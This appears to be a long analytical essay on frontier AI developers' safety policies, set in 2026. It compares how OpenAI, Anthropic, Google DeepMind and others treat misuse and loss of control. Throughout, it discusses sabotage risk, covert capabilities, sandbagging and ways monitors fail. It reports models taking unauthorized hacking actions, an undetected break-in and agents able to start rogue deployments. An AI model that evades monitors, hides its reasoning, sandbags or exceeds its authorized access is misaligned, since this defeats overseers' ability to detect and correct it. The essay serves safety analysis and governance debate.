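| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

Anthropic let an internal review team and METR read the passages it removed from the public version of its October pilot report (Bowman et al., 2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic argued its conclusion would also apply to future models, but only within a specified scope.

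In February, Anthropic made four claims about Opus 4.6:

- The company's usual training was relatively unlikely to produce a model that persistently pursued dangerous goals.
- Its tests had found no evidence of such goals.
- Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests.
- The model was not good enough at reasoning without leaving a readable trace, or at carrying out complex long-term plans, to do ambitious harm under Anthropic's monitoring and security.

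The claim about test results depends on the claim that the model couldn't hide its goals, because a clean result is weak evidence if the model could have hidden them. Anthropic's evidence about the model's goals therefore relied partly on limits to the model's capabilities.

Anthropic supported the claim about training by pointing out that people had used its earlier models widely without finding warning signs, and that Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor. It also had Opus 4.5 score its training environments from 0 to 100 for how much they might encourage a model to seek power. The grader failed to score a few environments, and none of the others scored above 18. In separate experiments, Anthropic's researchers had trained models to misbehave and found it hard to make the misbehavior subtle. For example, models trained to lie about a subject readily admitted to lying when pressed.

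This evidence gets weaker as models change. The researchers had experimented mainly on older models, and Anthropic acknowledged that good experience with one model is weak evidence about a much more capable one. When told to complete a suspicious side task during normal work, Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at doing so without attracting attention. Anthropic found this concerning but did not think it undermined the overall conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a separate report on the same model, found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places.

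By April the risk was rising even though alignment seemed to be improving. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released. But it also worked more autonomously than any earlier model and was much more capable, especially at software engineering and hacking. Those capabilities made it better at working around restrictions. The improvement over Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases, so Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with older models.

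Anthropic could no longer rely on limited access either. Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company assessed, and restrictions on its access were not enough to rule out any of them.

The company had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It believed that these errors posed no significant safety risk at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

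### The argument behind the August rating

Anthropic's August report covers eight dangers. A model could do poor work across many safety projects or sabotage particular ones. It could hide flaws in code or poison data in ways that help later models. It could escape from the company or operate inside it without authorization. It could also interfere with other AI developers or major governments.

Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is behavior it has already seen, such as breaking rules to finish a task. The other two are severe problems that it might have missed: pervasive misalignment would affect the model in a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is

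risk = likelihood × harm × unmitigated share

This works like the earlier formula for the risk from a model's own actions, except that harm is the damage the model would do if nobody intervened, not its chance of success. Adding the results for the three kinds gives the total.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm | Unmitigated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
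| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with likelihood | Low |

The three rows depend on different evidence. Anthropic has already observed some misalignment, so the likelihood of that misalignment is not in doubt. It considers the harm low because the models seemed to be trying to do their assigned tasks well and to have no further goal.

Pervasive misalignment would be much more dangerous, and Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent the resulting catastrophe. The low rating for this row therefore depends on pervasive misalignment being very unlikely.

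Context-dependent misalignment is harder to find because a test has to include the situation that triggers it. But another inability argument for low risk is that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic does not think its current models are capable enough to do that.

Anthropic separately considers routes to catastrophe outside its list of eight and misalignment that somebody deliberately builds into a model, and it rates both risks as low. It argues that few people would have a motive to build in misalignment and that they would find it difficult to avoid detection. For other routes, it relies mainly on having looked for them carefully. This is weaker support because a model might find a route its developers did not think of.

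When Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the records of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) later reported that the model's unauthorized actions affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. The product safeguards were off, so this rate doesn't show how often customers would see the behavior. But it suggests that, at least in hacking tests, known misalignment is common enough that the low rating depends on the harm staying small.

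### What follows if models can hide their behavior

Anthropic's most important claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities that would let a model deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain it. A model with these abilities could plan harm without leaving signs that a monitor would notice.

An example with invented numbers shows why this claim matters. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a new model has severe pervasive misalignment, and that a well-behaved model always passes the developer's tests. If a misaligned model can't hide its misalignment, the tests have a 95 percent chance of finding it, and a pass lowers the chance that the new model is misaligned from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000. If a misaligned model could hide well enough to leave the tests only a 10 percent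 chance, a pass would lower the figure from 1 percent to only about 0.9 percent.

If Anthropic underestimates its models' covert capabilities, its conclusion that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely loses most of the support it gets from tests of Mythos 5 and Model 2. Records from their training also become less reassuring, because the models could have hidden their aims there too. Experience with older models would still provide some evidence for the conclusion, provided those models were too weak to hide their aims. The experiments in which researchers found it hard to produce subtle misalignment would also provide some evidence, although Anthropic became less confident in that argument after the Hugging Face incident.

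The case against context-dependent misalignment, which was already weaker, would lose the same support. The conclusion about known misalignment would also be in doubt, because Anthropic might have seen only the misaligned behavior that its models failed to hide.

Anthropic's argument that it would stop most harm from internal use would also be weaker. The company expects a misaligned model to make many attempts to cause harm, many of them where monitors are running, so that the monitors notice at least one and staff can respond. Suppose a model makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 40 percent chance of happening under monitoring, and the monitors notice half of the attempts they see. The chance of catching at least one is about 99 percent. If the monitors notice only 2 percent of the attempts they see, the chance falls to about 15 percent. If the model also waits for a good opportunity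 and tries only once, the chance is below 1 percent.

Controls such as a block on outgoing network traffic would still offer some protection against a model that was better at hiding its intentions, because they don't depend on anyone noticing those intentions. But such a model might also be better at finding flaws in these controls.

Developers can test for covert capabilities. In April, Anthropic examined how well Mythos Preview could reason without revealing it, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. But a model that was good at hiding could deliberately do badly on these tests, which is called sandbagging. In its framework, OpenAI tells its testers to find a way around sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability.

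Anthropic argues that a model would be unlikely to go straight from being unable to hide to hiding perfectly. Less capable models would probably try to hide first and fail, which would warn the company. This argument is reasonable when each model is only slightly better than the last, but Anthropic lists the possibility of sudden changes among the limitations of its August argument. It also acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognize tests more often, than it believes.

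Monitors often read a model's written reasoning to see what it is planning, but training can make this evidence less reliable. Mowshowitz discusses several problems that Anthropic disclosed in August, including that its training had exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure. If training favors reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning whatever it is about to do, and monitors will then be less able to detect a harmful plan.

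### METR's review of the August argument

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's view of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk as of July. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

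The reviewers were much more critical of the argument itself. They called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The disagreement about why the risk is low matters more for future models than for the ones METR reviewed. A stronger model trained the same way may also be safe if the risk is low because Anthropic's training reliably produces well-aligned models, but it may not be if the risk is low because current models can't carry out a catastrophe.

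The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find gaps in the argument but had little chance of discovering incidents that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback, and their conclusions stayed the same. Their published criticism is some evidence that the veto right did not silence them, although a reviewer who needs a company's permission may still be more cautious from the start.

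### METR's study of four companies

METR had already found in its Frontier Risk Report that limited ability was an important barrier. It studied the four companies' agents from February 16 to March 16, 2026, and published the results in May. Each company gave METR its most capable internal model and that model's unedited reasoning, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a machine-made summary of the study.

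METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. Agents were already doing significant engineering work at the companies, as METR (2026) notes in a June progress report, so they had plenty of opportunity to start one.

Keeping a rogue deployment running would be much harder. It would use computing power and leave records, and once staff became suspicious, the agents would have to withstand a determined search. According to the URIBurner summary, the agents cannot fake the records of many logging systems consistently and without error.

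This result is less comforting than a finding that agents could not start a rogue deployment at all, because the companies' safety depended on noticing the problem and then investigating it better than the agents could hide it. The result also covers only one month, before Mythos 5 and Model 2, and an average across four companies can't show that the weakest one would notice in time.

METR argues that periodic studies of companies are a much more promising way to assess misalignment than studies of one model at its public release. A study tied to release can miss months of internal use, and it may reveal little about how staff use the model or what they let it access.

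### The limits of monitoring

As models become more capable, developers will have to rely more on catching harmful actions. Anthropic acknowledged in an October filing for its planned stock market listing that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external deployment and may miss behavior that is subtle or spread over many tasks (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*). For example, a model could do slightly worse work on a thousand safety experiments without any single experiment looking suspicious.

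Developers also use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, but Anthropic warned that the monitoring systems have themselves behaved badly. More capable models are getting better at evading oversight. For example, Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

A search of old records can also miss serious events. Anthropic's first search, in which an AI agent covered about 141,000 records, missed the fourth break-in by its models. An early version of Opus 4.6 carried out that break-in in January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic found the case in August while collecting records to share with METR.

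Anthropic had therefore published its February assessment of Opus 4.6 without knowing about the break-in. Its argument relied partly on the absence of warning signs, but a fairly obvious one had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A model that was trying to hide could presumably have gone unnoticed for longer. The break-in doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had the persistent dangerous goals that the assessment ruled out, and Anthropic found no sign that the model had tried to conceal evidence.

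The delay matters most when staff can't undo the harm. If a model plants a flaw in the company's code, staff can still remove it if they find it before anyone uses it. If a model copies itself to computers outside the company, a monitor that raises the alarm a week later may be too late. To prevent irreversible harm, the developer needs controls that block the action on every system where the model could take it.

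### Why the inability argument weakens with each model

Developers are trying to build models that can do more work with less supervision, and an inability argument becomes weaker as they succeed. In February, Anthropic said it would consider catastrophic sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything they did. It would consider sabotage highly plausible if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with little oversight, although the likelihood would then depend on whether the models had dangerous goals and how well people monitored them.

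By July, Anthropic's models may have been closer to being dangerous than the company thought. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a related danger, that AI could speed up research faster than society can handle. METR had far more access for this review than for the one on misalignment, including extensive unpublished data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That threshold is meant to come before the danger, so crossing it is compatible with a low risk, but a developer whose model has crossed it should be preparing arguments that don't depend on the model being weak.

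Those arguments would have to come from the other claims in OpenAI's list, and they would need stronger evidence than developers have now. To show that oversight works, a developer could train a model to be hostile and check that the monitors catch it. The hostile model would have to be at least as good at hiding as the real one, or the test would prove too little. OpenAI's framework already requires something close to this for its most capable models, since the company's argument has to hold up even if a model is able or inclined to undermine its safeguards.

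To show that a model has good values, a developer would need evidence that the model can't fake by behaving well in tests. One possible source is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Anthropic used some evidence of this kind for its earlier models, but said it had done a limited amount of this work.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, doubts that such evidence will arrive in time. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. Christiano does not think developers can yet rely on any proposed fix.

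Christiano also thinks the Hugging Face incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take control. On this reading, the agents' aims, and not only their abilities, limited the damage, which complicates METR's explanation for the low risk. But breaking into a company's servers is much easier than surviving once people start looking, and METR's study of the four companies suggests that agents in early 2026 could not have survived such a search for long.

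Christiano expects AI to begin automating AI research within a year or two, and thinks an uncontrolled group of agents could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and might succeed. These forecasts are about future models, so they are consistent with METR's finding that the risk from the July models was low, but they suggest that the finding could soon be out of date. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and risk management to stop later if they need to.

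## Where do developers' policies place the limit for each danger?

Most policies let a developer release a model that has crossed a misuse threshold if the developer adds misuse safeguards. Crossing a threshold for loss of control more often requires the developer to make an argument or publish a report, and occasionally to stop. Both patterns have exceptions, and the policies keep changing. Anthropic brought five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but version 2, from April 2025, still applies.

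### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI sets thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and "Critical" capability if it could open a new one. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model with "High" biological capability once it has misuse safeguards and security controls. For "High" cybersecurity capability, the framework also calls for misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use. A model reaches "High" in AI self-improvement when it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer working as their assistant would. At that level the framework requires only security controls, and protecting the model from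 outside thieves would not stop it from falsifying a safety test.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published when version 2 appeared, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. It still rates version 2 well above the first version, which had a single sentence on alignment. It also criticizes OpenAI for not specifying how confident it must be that its safeguards work. A company could call its monitors sufficient whether it was 60 or 99 percent confident in them.

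OpenAI has to halt development at "Critical" until it has specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level. The halt applies in all three areas, so it covers a model that could help experts create a new pathogen as well as one that could improve itself without people. In cybersecurity, the "Critical" level covers both misuse and misalignment. OpenAI describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which is dangerous whether a criminal or the model chooses the target. OpenAI itself decides when the protections are good enough to resume, as it did for Astra.

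Some of the abilities that matter most for loss of control have no threshold. OpenAI's framework lists long-range autonomy, self-replication, sandbagging and undermining safeguards as Research Categories, which means OpenAI studies them but has not set a level at which it must act. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, did have thresholds for model autonomy. In 2025 OpenAI decided to track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. As a result, a model that learned to copy itself across the internet would cross a threshold only if it was also capable enough at hacking or self-improvement. It probably would be capable enough at hacking, since copying itself would usually mean breaking into other people's computers. But a model already inside a company with broad permissions might need much less hacking skill.

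OpenAI has also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, and it would have to announce the decision.

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's safeguards have gone beyond what its written policy requires. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated back to 2023. OpenAI was also adding alignment and security safeguards earlier in development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections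 for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and defenses against both misuse and misalignment after release. These protections are considerably broader than those in Version 2 of the framework, which requires misalignment safeguards for internal use only when a model is good enough at hacking.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed stricter limits for the whole industry, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They call for shared capability thresholds that a developer could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and want the first threshold to prioritize whether people can still monitor the model. The thresholds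 would apply to general capability, so a developer could not get past them just by blocking questions about weapons. OpenAI has not said what evidence would count as sufficient.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic's original 2023 policy was stricter than its current one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This commitment covered both misuse and misalignment.

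Anthropic had already changed its threshold for loss of control by then. Its first policy required stronger protections for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024, the company made this threshold a checkpoint, which leads to more testing and faster preparation but does not automatically require stronger protections. It had concluded that these abilities, at the levels it had originally considered, did not warrant its ASL-3 protections. OpenAI stopped treating self-replication as a trigger for stronger protections about six months after Anthropic did.

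Anthropic added a threshold for AI research instead, and in March 2025 split it in two. A model crossed the lower threshold, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic then had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain in writing how it had reduced them. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but it found this increasingly difficult to rule out and was relying on more subjective judgments than it liked. It had therefore promised to write sabotage reports for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and the February report on Opus 4.6 was the first of these.

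In May 2025, Anthropic excluded more kinds of insiders from the attackers its security standard covers, and its reasons differed for misuse and misalignment. For misuse, it argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft. For AI R&D-4, it argued that the danger was mostly sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which generally did not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

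### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, replaced the commitment to pause with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations in the second list "unilaterally".

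Its reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. The developer that paused would also become less able to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic did not think this situation had arisen yet, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

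This reason works better for misuse than for loss of control. A rival's unguarded model reduces the uplift Anthropic's model gives a novice, who could use the rival's instead. But a misaligned Claude could do just as much harm to Anthropic's own research if a rival's model were also misaligned. For loss of control, the reason therefore depends on the world being safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which is much harder to test than whether two models give similar help with biology.

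Critics also object that Anthropic broke a promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and argues that people had relied on the old one when making important decisions. He adds that if Anthropic's recommendations describe what safety requires, anything less is presumably not enough. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That makes the change less surprising, but it also means that the original pause was a weaker limit than many readers thought.

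### Weapons and sabotage in the current version

Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, has four thresholds. The first two are the ones called CB-1 and CB-2 above.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every frontier developer should show | Does Anthropic expect to meet this standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including classifiers, controls on exemptions, jailbreak testing and security | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights | Yes, without a guarantee, because attackers adapt |
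| New chemical and biological weapons | Extend these protections to more uses; advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the likeliest threats | The same for well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security | No stated expectation |
| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' capabilities and tendencies, the monitoring, and the overall risk | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Yes, without a guarantee, because models may detect and manipulate tests |
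| Automated research | Log and analyze all critical AI development; pursue ambitious security research; assess alignment; improve jailbreak testing; publish reports for outside review | Neither attackers, insiders nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe | Expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but gives no guarantee |

Anthropic's plan for known weapons names protections that can be checked, such as classifiers that must be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Its plan for misaligned systems is mainly a promise to report, and doesn't name a control that has to be running. Anthropic also has a general duty to keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes, or to track and disclose noteworthy changes. So a control can become part of the policy once Anthropic reports it, but Anthropic can later replace it and explain why.

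The two thresholds also allow different safety arguments. Once a model has crossed the threshold for known weapons, its developer can no longer argue that it is too weak to help. A model crosses the sabotage threshold as soon as it could plausibly carry out the sabotage, so its limitations may still be the best evidence of safety. Anthropic therefore allows the case to be fairly simple at first and to "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects developers to add the measures against sabotage described earlier, such as code review. METR thinks the risk is low mainly because capability is limited, which suggests that Anthropic's case is still closer to the simpler kind.

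Whether a model crosses the sabotage threshold also depends on how people use it. The threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act independently and deceive. A company could keep a capable model below the threshold by limiting its access. It could also cross the threshold without releasing anything if it gave an existing model more access.

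Anthropic also has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater misalignment or research-automation risks than the models it has already analyzed. The policy does not require it to publish the analysis before using the model, but protections against known weapons have to be in place from the start when customers get access to a model.

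### What happened when Anthropic met its research threshold

The strictest row in Anthropic's policy concerns automated research. A developer meets this threshold if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

Anthropic measures the pace by the improvement in its models, not by how much work its researchers get done. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses 3 times as much computing power and makes its methods 3 times as efficient. The combined effect is a ninefold increase. Doubling the pace means making two normal years of progress in one, which is a factor of

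9 × 9 = 81

The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It also acknowledged that the threshold had been hard to define in a usable way.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the acceleration below the threshold factor of 2 in August, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. A difference of 0.03 is too small to separate a safe company from a dangerous one, so little should depend on which side of 2 the estimate falls.

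On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed. That is sensible for a danger that could develop quickly, since benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic has not disclosed which models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

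Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop training or withdraw a model. Anthropic plans to do more security research, keep better records of its AI development, and test alignment systematically. It told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. The policy also requires an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Since Anthropic based its announcement on future models, it is unclear whether this requirement applies yet.

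### When Anthropic would have to delay

The policy does contain two commitments to delay development and deployment, both of which depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must first make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
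- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it must at least match their protections, and delay until it does.

Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation the collective action argument is about and may be the most dangerous one. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but this leaves the decision to the company.

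Anthropic has since adopted a small limit of its own. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

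Unlike a misuse safeguard, the waiting period limits what a model can do inside the company, and it applies no matter how well Anthropic screens its customers. But it covers only research meant to improve capabilities. If Anthropic lets the new model do safety research during those two weeks, the model could still falsify the results.

Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Even if it took six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level once AI starts improving itself in earnest, which he considers optimistic, the waiting periods would add at most 84 days. The delay would be useful if evaluators could find a dangerous flaw within two weeks and Anthropic then kept the model away from further work. Otherwise it would mostly postpone the same risk.

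### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels for misuse, the company prepares a safety case. It makes the model generally available only if its governance body judges that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI's rule for "High" biological capability is a similar condition for release.

Google DeepMind added misalignment to its framework more gradually. Version 2.0, from February 2025, had an exploratory section on deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control. It set two levels of instrumental reasoning, the ability of a model to understand its situation and get around oversight. At the first level, Google DeepMind could no longer rule out that a model without additional safeguards would significantly undermine human control, and it suggested automatically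 monitoring the model's written reasoning. At the second level, the model might be able to undermine control despite this monitoring, and Google DeepMind left the choice of protections to further research.

Version 3.0, from September 2025, kept the exploratory approach but added firmer rules for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Google DeepMind recognized that such models could do harm without anyone directing them, so it extended its safety case reviews, already done before external launches, to large-scale internal deployments of models at the advanced research levels. Version 3.1 followed in April 2026.

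Version 3.0's rule for internal use is close to a real condition for deployment, because the review is supposed to happen before the model is used. The rule is also broader in one respect than OpenAI's version 2, in which AI research ability does not trigger misalignment safeguards at "High". But a safety case can be weak, and Google DeepMind's own experts and executives decide whether it is good enough.

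### Other developers and the law

Other developers and the main laws differ in how they treat the two dangers. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, set thresholds only for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. xAI's framework of August 2025 set a numerical limit for each danger: its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests about dangerous topics, and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. The honesty limit is a very weak guard against loss of control, since a model could lie in 49 percent of cases and pass. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, a developer has to define levels of risk for loss of control, as it does for cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation, and decide whether each risk is acceptable before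 proceeding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them choose their own thresholds. The law counts a model that evades its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophe, and developers must also address the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight.

### Separate documents for compliance

SB 53 holds companies to the framework they publish for it, so it matters which document they use. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules, though it still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The new document includes risk tiers for loss of control, as well as for cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. The Preparedness Framework has no tracked category called loss of control, so OpenAI treats the danger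 more formally in its legal document than in its main safety policy.

Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz recounts that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, alleges this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, the legally enforceable document is weakest where a misaligned model would have the most opportunities. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz uses the same example to argue that companies could satisfy a reporting law with one document while making their real decisions under another.

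### The limits compared

| Policy or law | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | "High" biology or cybersecurity: release with misuse safeguards and security. "Critical": halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate protections | "High" cybersecurity: misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use. "High" self-improvement: security only. "Critical": halt, as for misuse. Self-replication and long-range autonomy: no threshold |
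| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known weapons: maintain listed safeguards. New weapons: extend them to more uses | High-stakes sabotage: report the risk, and expect to make a strong argument that it is low. Automated research: more security, records, tests and reports. Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | General release after the company accepts a safety case | Accelerated AI research: safety case before release and, at advanced levels, before large-scale internal use. Instrumental reasoning: exploratory levels and monitoring |
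| xAI, August 2025 | Answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | Lie less than half the time on a test of honesty |
| EU Code of Practice | Define levels of risk and proceed only if the risk is acceptable | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework with thresholds and follow it | The same, including the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use |

In developers' policies, misuse limits are broadly conditions for release, while loss-of-control limits are duties to argue that a model is safe, report on its risks or stop development. Anthropic's policy fits this description best, because it lists safeguards against weapons but mainly commits the company to reports about sabotage. OpenAI's policy fits less well, because its "Critical" level halts development for either danger and its rule on hacking makes misalignment safeguards a condition for large-scale internal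 use. Google DeepMind asks for a safety case in both areas.

A duty to argue can be as strict as a condition for release if somebody can reject the argument and stop the developer from going ahead. Under these three policies, the company makes that decision itself. It also does so for misuse, but outsiders can at least attack a released model and publish what they find. They cannot test a model this way if the company uses it only internally, so a limit on internal use depends much more on the company's own judgment or on access for independent evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to give such evaluators access, but Mowshowitz reports that neither has yet provided the full employee-like access it promised.

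## Which ceiling is reached first, and do developers draw the line in the right place?

A developer can safely release models only up to the lower of its two ceilings. A model above the misuse ceiling is too dangerous to release even if it is perfectly aligned, and a model above the loss-of-control ceiling is too dangerous even if all its customers are honest. Better misuse safeguards raise only the misuse ceiling, so they let the developer release a more capable model only while that ceiling is the lower one.

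### An example in months of progress

Suppose a developer measures capability in months of progress at its current pace. Month 0 is the capability of the most capable model it could release without misuse safeguards, and the loss-of-control ceiling is at month 10. These numbers are invented.

| Misuse safeguards | Misuse ceiling | Loss-of-control ceiling | Safe limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 0 | Month 10 | Month 0 |
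| Moderate | Month 6 | Month 10 | Month 6 |
| Strong | Month 15 | Month 10 | Month 10 |
| Very strong | Month 24 | Month 10 | Month 10 |

Strong safeguards raise the misuse ceiling by 15 months, but the developer gains only 10 because it reaches the misalignment ceiling first, at month 10. Further work on classifiers and vetting won't let it release more capable models until it raises the misalignment ceiling through better alignment, monitoring or containment. If it raised that ceiling to month 20, misuse would again be the limit, at month 15, assuming strong safeguards.

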